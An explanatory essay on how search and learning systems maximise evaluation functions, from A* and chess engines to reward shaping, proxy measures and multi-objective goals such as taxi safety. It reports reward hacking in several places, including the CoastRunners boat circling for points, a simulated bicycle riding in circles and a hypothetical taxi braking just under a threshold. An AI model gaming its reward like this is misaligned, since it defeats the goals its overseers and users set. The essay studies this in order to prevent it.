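# Encoding many-sided goals such as safety and user satisfaction in the evaluation functions that search maximises

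## How search uses an evaluation function, and why clear goals suit it

An evaluation function is a rule that gives a number to each option a computer might choose, such as a chess move, a delivery route or a draft answer to a question. A *search* procedure generates these options and uses the numbers to choose among them. Route planners and chess programs have worked this way for more than half a century. Some chatbots also do this, drafting several answers and sending the one that a second program rates highest.

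The evaluation function gives each candidate a number, called its *score*. The *overall goal* is everything the people concerned want from the system, and a candidate's *true value* is how well it meets that goal. Search chooses between candidates by score alone. If the scores rank candidates in the same order as their true values, a stronger search gives people more of what they want. When the orders differ, search still returns the candidate with the highest score, even if another has a higher true value.

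For some goals, such as winning a board game or finding the shortest road, programmers can write a score that stays accurate however hard the search tries to maximise it. Most of what people want from machines is less clearly defined. A hospital wants a staff schedule that keeps waiting times short, lets nurses rest, still works during a flu outbreak and leaves patients content, and somebody has to turn all of that into numbers. Looking closely at two cases where this is fairly easy helps show why it is hard for the hospital.

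### The shortest road

Take four places, S, A, B and G, and five two-way roads between them. The road from S to A is 1 km long, S to B is 4 km, A to B is 2 km, A to G is 6 km and B to G is 3 km. A driver wants the shortest way from S to G. The overall goal has a single part here, distance. (The usual word for one part of an overall goal is an *objective*.)

On a map this small anyone can list the routes. S–A–G and S–B–G are both 7 km, S–A–B–G is 6 km, and the roundabout S–B–A–G is 12 km. On a national road map the list is hopelessly long, so a program has to build routes piece by piece and decide at each step which unfinished route to extend. The standard method is an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. It gives every place *n* that it has reached the number

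f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the shortest way found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. For roads, Hart and his co-authors suggested the straight-line distance. The program keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet explored, takes the one with the lowest f, and looks up every road leading out of it, which the literature calls *expanding* the place. Low is good because f is a cost; put a minus sign in front and the program is choosing the highest score.

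Let the estimates be 5 at S, 4 at A, 2 at B and 0 at G. The search then runs as follows.

| Step | Place expanded | Its f | New or improved entries on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0 + 5 = 5 | A: 1 + 4 = 5; B: 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | A | 1 + 4 = 5 | B: 3 + 2 = 5, replacing 6; G: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 3 | B | 3 + 2 = 5 | G: 6 + 0 = 6, replacing 7 |
| 4 | G | 6 + 0 = 6 | Stop, with the route S–A–B–G |

At step 2 the program has a complete route to G, 7 km long, but stopping there would give the wrong answer. A* stops only when G has the lowest f on the list. B's f is still 5, so a route through B could be shorter than 7 km, and expanding B finds one that is.

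The guarantee that A* finds the shortest route depends on h never exceeding the true remaining distance. The true distances here are 6 from S, 5 from A and 3 from B, so the estimates 5, 4 and 2 meet this condition. Suppose A* were about to stop at G with a route longer than the best one. Some place on the best route must then still be on the list, reached by the best way but not yet expanded. Its g is exact and its h is no more than the true remainder, so its f is at most the length of the best route, which is lower than the f of the longer route to G. Since A* always takes the place with the lowest f, it would have expanded this place first, so it cannot stop with the longer route. Hart and colleagues also assume that every road is longer than some fixed positive length, which rules out an endless search.

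Break the condition and the guarantee goes with it. Raise the estimate at B from 2 to 5, say, when the true distance is 3. After step 2, B then has f = 3 + 5 = 8 while G has 7, and the program stops with S–A–G, a kilometre too long. Estimates that are too low do no such harm. Even h = 0 everywhere gives the right answer, and the only price is extra work, since the program no longer has any reason to favour places near the goal. (On this particular map there is no price at all, because a search with h = 0 expands the same four places in the same order.)

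When a route is complete, nothing remains to estimate, so h is 0 and f is the route's actual length. The score is an estimate during the search but exact when the program makes its final choice, which is true of few evaluation functions.

### Chess

In chess, a program has to rely on an estimate of how good a position is until the game is nearly over. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out the method that chess programs followed for decades. Shannon chose chess as a first problem for "thinking" machines partly because the allowed moves and the final goal, checkmate, are sharply defined.

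Chess has, in principle, an exact evaluation function. With correct play on both sides, every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black, so a perfect score would be +1, 0 or −1. A machine that could compute this score would need to look only one move ahead. Such a function is known for some simpler games, such as Nim, in which players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Nobody has a similar shortcut for chess. Shannon estimated that a game can unfold in some 10^120 ways, and that a machine checking one of them every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

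So he proposed an approximate score, built from things that a machine can count:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w is for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward and isolated pawns), and m is for mobility, the number of legal moves. Suppose White is a knight ahead but has one more doubled pawn than Black and ten fewer legal moves. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = +1.5, so White is ahead by the equivalent of about a pawn and a half. The king's weight is 200 so that no other advantage can outweigh losing it.

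Material and mobility are *proxy measures*, quantities that a program can compute and uses in place of one it cannot, here the prospect of winning. Shannon called his 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and thought that probably any principle of chess has a counterexample. The formula is also badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen takes Black's queen, the formula puts White nine points ahead until Black takes back on the next move.

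Search makes up for some of this. The program looks ahead from each move and assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine positions to score. After Black's best reply, White's first move leads to a score of +1, the second to −7 and the third to −6, so White plays the first. This is called *minimax* because the program takes the minimum over Black's replies and then the maximum over its own moves. The procedure extends to any number of moves by working back from the furthest positions. The queen exchange no longer causes trouble if the search goes one move further, to the recapture. Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply the formula only in quiet positions, with no captures pending.

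IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a very large version of this design. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that after the defeat the team judged the machine's search good enough and spent the great majority of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, expanding it from around 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific mistakes the team had seen in the Kasparov games or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, examining 126 million positions a second on average during its longer searches.

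Deep Thought 2, an earlier machine from the same project, illustrates the effect of a missing feature. A game is much more likely to end in a draw when each side has one bishop left and the two bishops run on squares of opposite colours, but the machine's evaluation hardware could not detect this. The engineers thought the gap serious enough to patch in software, and they kept the patch even though it slowed the machine down and caused odd behaviour where software and hardware met. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) states the general problem: "Chess computers optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize." The results could look strange to a human player. Hsu's remedy was to put as much chess knowledge as would fit onto the chip and to keep the weights adjustable, so that the team could correct a weakness when it showed up during a match.

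### Evaluations fitted to results

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced the handwritten list with a neural network. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move, which steers the search, and a single number between −1 and +1, which is the evaluation. The program played a very large number of games against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its evaluations of that game's positions closer to the final result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss).

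That result is AlphaZero's *reward signal*, the number that a learning system receives for its behaviour in training. Training aims to maximise the reward signal, as search maximises an evaluation function. AlphaZero's network learns to forecast the reward, and search uses this forecast as its evaluation. The network is trained to minimise the squared difference between forecast and result, so its best forecast is the average result. If a hundred games from similar positions end in 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses, the best number to give those positions is (60 − 10) / 100 = 0.5. A developer can check the network's evaluations by collecting positions that it scores at 0.5 and seeing whether their games average about that result.

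A better evaluation can replace much of the search. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero looked at about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the strongest conventional program it played. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero's range as the more surprising achievement, since one design reached the top level in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with far more possible positions. A Shannon-style formula had never worked well in Go because nobody had written down useful rules of thumb for the game.

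Handwritten evaluation has since largely disappeared from the strongest chess engines. Stockfish added a small, fast neural network in August 2020, using a design that Yu Nasu had proposed for shogi two years earlier. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero more closely. Developers train these networks on enormous numbers of positions to predict the results of games or the scores of deeper searches. When they disagree about a change, they play the new version against the old one and compare their scores.

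### Why these goals suit search

In both cases, the rules determine the result, whatever anyone thinks of it. A position is checkmate if it meets the definition in the rules of chess, and adding the distances along S–A–B–G gives 6 km. AlphaZero could train without a human judge because a program could use the rules of chess to score every game instantly and without error.

Game results are easy to obtain and certain, so developers can find mistakes in the evaluation. Shannon guessed that one extra legal move is worth a tenth of a pawn. If the right figure is a fifth, a program using a tenth will lose more games than it should, and a developer who suspects this can try a fifth and compare the scores. The Deep Blue team worked this way for a year. Their evaluation contained several thousand proxy measures, and each had to be right only insofar as that helped the program win. In chess, deeper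 search also compensates for an imperfect evaluation, although theorists have constructed games in which looking further ahead makes play worse.

Forbidden moves never reach the evaluation function, because the search doesn't generate them. Deep Blue's chip had a separate move generator, an eight-by-eight grid of circuits laid out like a chessboard, which generated only moves of the kinds that chess allows. A* likewise works from a list of the roads that exist. The programmer therefore doesn't have to set a penalty, in pawns, for moving a rook diagonally, and there is no risk that a strong search will find a position good enough to outweigh it.

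Distance also suits search because it can be added up. The length of a route in kilometres is the sum of the lengths of its roads, so A* needs to keep only the shortest route it has found to each place. At step 2 it had found two routes to B, 4 km by the direct road and 3 km through A. Whatever the driver does after B adds the same distance to both, so the 4 km route can never become the shorter one and the program discards it. Keeping one route per place is no longer enough when there are two measures that do not convert into each other, such as distance and tolls, because the longer route may be cheaper. Chess evaluations also have a common unit. Shannon's was the pawn, and AlphaZero's is the expected result of the game.

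Finally, nothing outside the game matters in chess. Shannon needed five items to describe a position completely, leaving aside the rule about repeated positions: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how long it has been since a capture or a pawn move. Both players can see all of this, and luck plays no part after they draw for colours. A move cannot injure a bystander or use up something other people need, so an evaluation function based only on the position leaves out nothing that matters to the game.

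### Hints that leave the goal alone

A clear goal can still be hard to learn from. In *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, a reward that arrives only at the very end gives an untrained program almost no guidance. Programmers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. This is easy to do badly. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998, rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal.

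In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which hints are safe. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper reduce the bicycle problem to four stops in a row. Each move between neighbouring stops, in either direction, loses 1 point, and stepping from the last stop to the goal earns 100. A rider who goes straight from the first stop to the goal gets −3 + 100 = 97. If each forward move between stops also earns 3 points, the straight ride earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. But going forward one stop and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat this for ever, eventually earning more than by reaching the goal.

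We can fix this by giving each stop a number, its *potential*, and adding the change in potential to the rider's score on every move. Suppose the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, and 9 at the goal. A forward move along the row still brings 3 extra points, but a backward move now takes away 3 extra, so the pointless round trip is worth −2, as it was before the hints were added. The straight ride scores 106 and a ride with one round trip scores 104, compared with 97 and 95 without the hints. Every ride to the goal gains the same 9 points, so the ranking stays the same.

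In general notation, a move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the *discount factor*, a number no greater than 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step that they lie in the future. Add up the discounted extras over a whole run and nearly everything cancels, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), T being the number of steps. If the potential of every final state is 0, all that is left is −Φ(first state), and nothing the learner does can change that. The *policy* (the rule for choosing actions) that was best without the hints is therefore best with them, and the reverse holds too. The same subtraction applies to every policy, as Klassen notes, so nearly best policies stay nearly best.

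*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that, for runs of finite length, every final state must have potential zero. If this holds, the best policy stays the same even when the potential is quite wrong elsewhere. Klassen's row of stops has only one ending, so a potential of 9 there does no harm. But if a run could also end in a ditch with a potential of 200, while the goal had a potential of 0, the bonus for ending in the ditch would be large enough to change the best policy.

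Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, makes a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows more about the particular environment has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that keep the best policies the same. Designers still use bonuses outside these limits. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which deals with rewards that language models write, points out that a bonus paid at every step can make it worthwhile to prolong a task, and that even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone may change which policy is best.

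A* uses the same device. Suppose we replace the length of each road from x to y on the road map with its length plus h(y) − h(x). S–A becomes 1 + 4 − 5 = 0, A–B becomes 0, B–G becomes 1, S–B becomes 1 and A–G becomes 2. The 6 km route now measures 1 and the two 7 km routes measure 2, so every route has shrunk by 5, the estimate at S. When the estimates never fall by more than the length of the road between two places, as here, A* on the original map does the same work as a search without estimates on the altered map. The estimates make the search quicker without changing the order of the routes.

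The theorem concerns only which behaviour is best once learning has finished, so it gives no protection during learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) points out that in navigation, a learner whose best policy is unchanged may still wander into dangerous states while it is learning. Adding a constant to the potential also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes how learning proceeds. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that for several common algorithms, a learner that receives these hints makes the same updates as one that receives no hints but starts with the potential as its first guess at how good each state is. That guess can save a lot of time, and experience eventually overrides it.

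Bahrpeyma (2026) observes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical result of 1999 concerns a fixed potential, whereas in present systems both the learner and the sources of guidance change during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that vary over time, provided the extra reward keeps the right form. But all these results take the original reward as given. If that reward ranks the wrong behaviour first, potential-based hints will help the learner find that behaviour sooner.

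### A taxi

Suppose a company wants a driverless taxi that is quick, safe, comfortable and liked by its passengers. Finding a quick route is close to the problem that A* solves, with minutes in place of kilometres. But the four goals together have almost none of the properties that made the earlier goals easy.

No rule determines whether a ride went well. A ride that arrives three minutes early after two hard stops is a success for a passenger with a train to catch but a failure for one with a sleeping baby. The company can choose a definition of a good ride for its own purposes, but passengers may not agree with it.

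Every arrival helps correct the estimate of travel time, but hardly any ride helps correct the estimate of safety, because most dangerous driving ends without an accident. A car that passes cyclists too closely may do so thousands of times before it hits one. Passenger ratings are more common than crashes, but many passengers leave none, and a low rating may be about the fare.

The map can leave out wrong-way travel on one-way streets, just as a move generator leaves out illegal moves. It cannot leave out driving too fast for a wet road or too close to a pushchair, because these depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. Even the written rules have exceptions. For example, most people would want the taxi to cross a solid white line to get round a broken-down lorry, after checking that the road was clear.

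The goals also have no common unit. Minutes, the chance of an injury, jolts and star ratings can be added together only after somebody decides how much of one is worth how much of another, and no final score can show whether that decision was wrong. Even comfort may not be a simple sum, since one emergency stop can be worse than twenty gentle ones. The program cannot discard routes as freely as A* did. If it can reach a junction in three minutes with hard braking or in four without, it has to keep both options, because which is better depends on the rest of the ride and on the passenger.

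A taxi's driving, unlike a move in a board game, affects people whom the company's four goals leave out, such as other drivers, residents asleep on a side street and the next customer waiting to be picked up. If a short cut past a school at closing time saves two minutes, a score with no term for the children on the pavement will count those two minutes as pure gain.

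## Turning a broad goal into things that can be measured

The taxi company must first list what it wants from a ride, and people often leave important objectives off such lists. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list the objectives that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. The students then read a prepared list of 28 possible objectives and ticked those relevant to them. The 62 who filled in the forms correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but only 6.0 of these matched anything they had written themselves. Seven in ten had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and one in ten had missed the one they ranked first.

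The average student had missed four of their ten most important objectives, so the extra ticks on the printed list included things that mattered to them, though such a list may also encourage people to tick things they barely care about. In a project at a high-tech company, one of the three researchers asked 12 executives separately for the company's objectives and combined their answers into one list. A taxi company could do the same with passengers, cyclists and people who live along the routes.

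### Asking why each objective matters

A *fundamental objective* is something people want for its own sake, such as arriving unhurt. A *means objective* is one they want because it leads to something else, such as avoiding traffic. People's first lists of objectives usually mix the two. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, built his method of value-focused thinking around separating them. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review, he argues that people should work out what they care about before they look at the available options, since options matter only as ways of getting it.

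One way to separate the objectives is to ask why each one on the list is important, add any new objective that the answer names, and ask the same question about that one. A taxi company might want to avoid roadworks because they cause delays, and to avoid delays because passengers want short journeys, which is a reasonable place to stop. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists some companion questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back to the means, and "What do you mean by that?" breaks a vague objective into parts.

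Whether an objective is a means or an end depends on the person and the decision. Bond and colleagues give the example of "increase my knowledge", which is a means for a student who wants a higher salary and an end for one who enjoys knowing things. Keeney writes in *Value-Focused Thinking* that an end in one decision may be a means in another. Short journeys are an end when planning a route but a means when a city is deciding whether to build a tram line.

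The score should leave out means objectives, partly because they lead to double counting. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for the oil industry, gives the example of a pipeline, where fewer accidents mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and less time out of service. A score that counts both accidents and deaths therefore counts the same harm twice. Suppose the taxi's score subtracts one point for each minute of travel and another for each minute in traffic, although passengers dislike traffic only because it takes time. A 20-minute route with 10 minutes of traffic scores −30 and a clear 25-minute route scores −25, so search picks the slower route.

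The designer may also be wrong about what an action will lead to. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor is mistaken about which switch is which, so no reward function that looks right to the supervisor will send the agent to the safe state. This is true only because rewards are given for actions and the agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so it can earn a reward only for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, confusion about the switches would do no harm.

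### Finding a measure for each objective

The next step is to find a proxy measure for each fundamental objective. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational (people can collect it in practice) and understandable. These properties often conflict. For example, the number of people injured is a direct measure of safety, but injuries are too rare for it to be very useful.

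*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns Keeney's approach into a procedure for people with no background in reinforcement learning. Its running example is similar to the taxi example.

| Objectives first listed | Fundamental objective | Proxy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
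| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction, as a number |

A clock and a bill measure trip duration and cost directly, but peak acceleration is only a loose proxy for collisions. Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective has some set of measures that captures it, and the rest of their procedure depends on this assumption. If an objective has no such measures, they suggest redefining it. But a company that redefined safety as smooth driving because it could not measure safety would then have a different goal.

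Road data gives some idea of how well the collision measure might work. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of crash reports in California and Virginia. Hard braking showed up on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did. After allowing for road type, ramps and the number of lanes, stretches with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1.4% more in California. A company that used Virginia data to decide how much a hard stop should count would be wrong by a factor of about ten in California.

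The study also compares stretches of road, whereas a taxi company needs to compare ways of driving. A junction where many people brake hard is probably dangerous. But a car that brakes hard less often isn't necessarily safer, since it may be failing to stop for things it should stop for.

Shi and Knox list three problems designers may face at this stage, with a remedy for each. If an objective has no measure, they recommend breaking it into more concrete parts. Safety, for example, might be split into distance from cyclists, speed in the wet and stopping at red lights. This helps, but the designer then has to list every part of safety, the task the students found so hard.

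If the system cannot observe a measure during training, Shi and Knox recommend substituting something earlier in the chain of causes. For collisions, this could be the gap to the car in front. But the gap is a means objective, the kind that the first step removed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can draw an agent away from the final goal. In its main example, the agent earns a large reward M for reaching the final goal, then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that stays at an intermediate goal earns an average of M/20 per step. If M is 100 and each success is followed by 99 unrewarded steps, pursuing the final goal earns 1 point per step and staying at the intermediate goal earns 5, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the final goal. Similarly, a taxi that earns points for every second with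 a long gap in front could score very well by hanging back on an empty road.

The remaining problem is that the system can raise some measures without doing what people want. The advice is to use several measures, chosen so that the system can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what people want. This works if the measures miss different things. Peak braking, jerk and steering angle all describe the car's own movement, and a taxi can keep all three low while passing 20 centimetres from a cyclist. A sensor that records the distance to the cyclist would help more than a fourth measure of smoothness.

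### Dropping measures that repeat each other

By now the company probably has more measures than it needs. Shi and Knox draw an arrow from each measure to every other measure it affects, and give each one a cost. They then look for the lowest-cost set that *covers* every measure the designer wants to account for. A measure is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. A measure with no causes in the diagram has to be in the set to be covered.

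Suppose the gap to the car in front and the road surface both affect the hardest jolt of a ride, and the jolt affects the passenger's comfort rating. The gap and the surface each take 2 units of effort to measure, the jolt takes 1 and the rating takes 5. The designer wants to account for the jolt and the rating, and measuring the jolt alone covers both with 1 unit of effort. If the cleanliness of the car also affects the rating and takes 3 units to measure, the jolt alone is no longer enough. The set that takes the least effort is then the jolt and the cleanliness, at 4 units.

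Shi and Knox prove that a set covers the wanted measures exactly when it blocks every path along the arrows from a starting point to a wanted measure. Fast methods for finding the cheapest blocking set in a network have long existed, so a computer can find one even for large diagrams.

The answer depends on the diagram. If the designer forgets about cleanliness, the algorithm returns the jolt as a sufficient measure. When two measures affect each other, as trip time and collisions do, Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from the one measured first. The arrows also leave out the size and shape of an effect. If discomfort grows with the square of the jolt, a jolt of 4 is four times as bad as a jolt of 2, but a weighted sum of the measures will count it as twice as bad. The weights are set later by asking people to compare pairs of rides. The paper contains proofs and examples but no experiments,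 so nobody has yet shown that non-experts write better reward functions this way.

### How measures fail

Sometimes the designer leaves an objective out altogether, as with the taxi's short cut past the school.

Sometimes a measure in the score stops tracking its objective when conditions change. For example, hard braking is a fair sign of danger on a dry road. But tyres can't grip ice well enough to brake hard, so a taxi can record very gentle stops even when the road is dangerous.

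A system can also get a high score in a way that fails the overall goal, which is called *reward hacking*. If the company counts every stop above some threshold of deceleration, a taxi can lower the count without making passengers any safer, by braking just below the threshold or by running an amber light instead of stopping.

The right repair depends on how the evaluation function failed. If it leaves out an objective, adding a term can help. Extra terms don't help when a measure fails in some conditions, such as on ice, so designers need to test the measure in the conditions where people will rely on it. If the system improves a measure directly, without doing the job, the designer has to find a measure that is hard to improve that way.

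OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what became the standard example of reward hacking, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the game gives no direct reward for progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

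The score did not count finishing the race, and the agent could hit the targets without making progress. The score had seemed a good measure because human players hit targets as they race. DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. On that reading, the boat's failure is of the same kind as that of the simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

### What happens to the attributes left out

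CoastRunners is one game with one badly placed group of targets. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about scores that cover only some of the things people value.

The model has L attributes, and the true value rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with each attribute. Once the resources are used up, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The score depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. Search continues until the score is as high as possible.

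Under these assumptions, if the search settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its lowest level there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the search could use to raise an attribute in the score. That would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

Suppose a company divides 10 units of effort between punctuality, x, and comfort, y, but scores only punctuality. The true value is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before.

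| x (scored) | y (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The score rises from the first row to the last. The true value also rises at first, because punctuality is scarce and gaining a unit of it adds more value than losing a unit of comfort removes. The two effects are equal at x = 5. A company that checked its results only up to that point would conclude that its score worked well.

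Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a feed of recommended posts with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the attributes cannot go below zero, the score is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero, which gives a true value of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give a true value of 20.

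In both examples the loss has a limit. The company ends up with 3.16 and can do no worse. If we replace the square roots with logarithms, the true value falls without limit as y approaches zero. A second theorem gives conditions for such unlimited loss. Roughly, it requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Optimising the score will then push the true value below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

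The assumptions exclude some ordinary scores. If the company gives no credit for punctuality above 5, the score no longer always rises with x and the theorem does not apply. Taking the last five units from comfort then neither raises nor lowers the score, so search may still take them. The first theorem also doesn't imply that the final state is bad. If people care very little about the omitted attribute, the gains elsewhere may justify losing all of it.

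Including every attribute in a score doesn't help if the score gets some of them wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that a score can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want, and gives a condition under which such scores can also be catastrophic. In a separate model in the paper, a railway junction has four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A score that agrees on the first three but gives the crash 1.0 is right in three cases out of four, and search will choose the crash. These results show that a bad score can pass a test of average agreement, but not how often training would produce one.

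Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work within their model. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant. If the scored attributes contribute to the score in the same way as they do to the true value, any increase in the score then increases the true value. Suppose the company starts with x = 1 and y = 4 and has 5 units of effort to spare. With y fixed, search can raise x to 6, which raises the true value from 3 to 4.45. In the original example, all 10 units were in use, so fixing y would leave nothing to gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged.

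Another remedy is to keep changing the score. At each check, the person in charge scores the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the true value gained per unit of resources. With punctuality at x = 1 and comfort at y = 9, the sensitivities are 0.50 and 0.17, so the company scores punctuality and stops near x = 5, where the two sensitivities are equal. This method guarantees an improvement as long as the system wastes no resources and changes little between checks. If it can waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once, because it might destroy a lot of comfort for a tiny gain in punctuality.

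The two remedies also work together. If the score contains only the most and least sensitive attributes at each check, everything else stays fixed, and U and C meet some further conditions on their shape, the process reaches the best possible state. But somebody has to know at every check how much each attribute matters, including those that nobody has managed to put into a score.

### Can anyone finish the list?

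Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argues that no partial list of what matters is safe to give a powerful enough optimiser. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is inside a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user specifies the greatest possible distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

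Each patch excludes one disaster that the user has thought of. Most disasters never come to mind, because a person planning a rescue doesn't consider blowing up the building. The user also cares about much more than survival, including whether the person being rescued is burned or terrified and whether the dog dies, and how much each of these matters depends on the others. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a 2024 note, he adds that the essay is about the complexity of human values and doesn't claim that a machine could not learn to predict them. Whether language models already fill in the unstated wants is therefore a separate question.

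*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes a more modest version of the argument, using the term *negative side effects*. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. The paper expects side effects to be bad on average, because people have often arranged the world the way they like it. That suggests a general penalty for changing the environment, instead of a separate list of side effects to avoid for every task, though the penalty still requires a definition of "change". *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that the same effect may help one party and hurt another.

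Yudkowsky's argument has a good answer for ordinary tasks, where the program has far fewer options. The Outcome Pump can bring about anything physics allows, but a route planner can only choose between roads. Its score can safely ignore anything that is the same on every route, since that cannot affect which route is best. Keeney's method builds this in by matching the fundamental objectives to the available options. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the omitted attributes stay constant because the program cannot change them.

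Even a bounded decision, such as choosing a business school, can require a long list. In that case 28 items covered nearly everything the students cared about, but the average student had missed more than half of the relevant ones. The list also has to change when the options change. A program that only picks routes needs terms for time, tolls, danger and noise. If the company later lets it set fares and send messages to passengers, it will also need terms for fairness and honesty, and nothing in the old list will show that they are missing.

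## Measuring user satisfaction

The taxi company can measure satisfaction, one of its four goals, by asking passengers for a star rating at the end of each ride. The rating records how the passenger felt at that moment. She may give five stars for a fast ride and discover the next morning that it cost her a toll. Another passenger may mark down a slow ride without ever learning that the car was avoiding ice. Companies have several other ways to measure satisfaction, and the results often disagree.

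| Measure | What it records | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | What people did | At once, for every user | Whether they were glad they did it |
| Star ratings, thumbs up or down, emoji reactions | The verdict of those who chose to give one | Within minutes | Everyone who stayed silent, and anything users find out later |
| Side-by-side choices | Which of two answers someone prefers | At once, but only if the company offers two | Whether either answer was any good |
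| Surveys | What people say they want | When the company asks | What people don't notice or won't admit |
| Later ratings and regret | A judgement made after the consequences | Days or months later | Harm that people never recognise |
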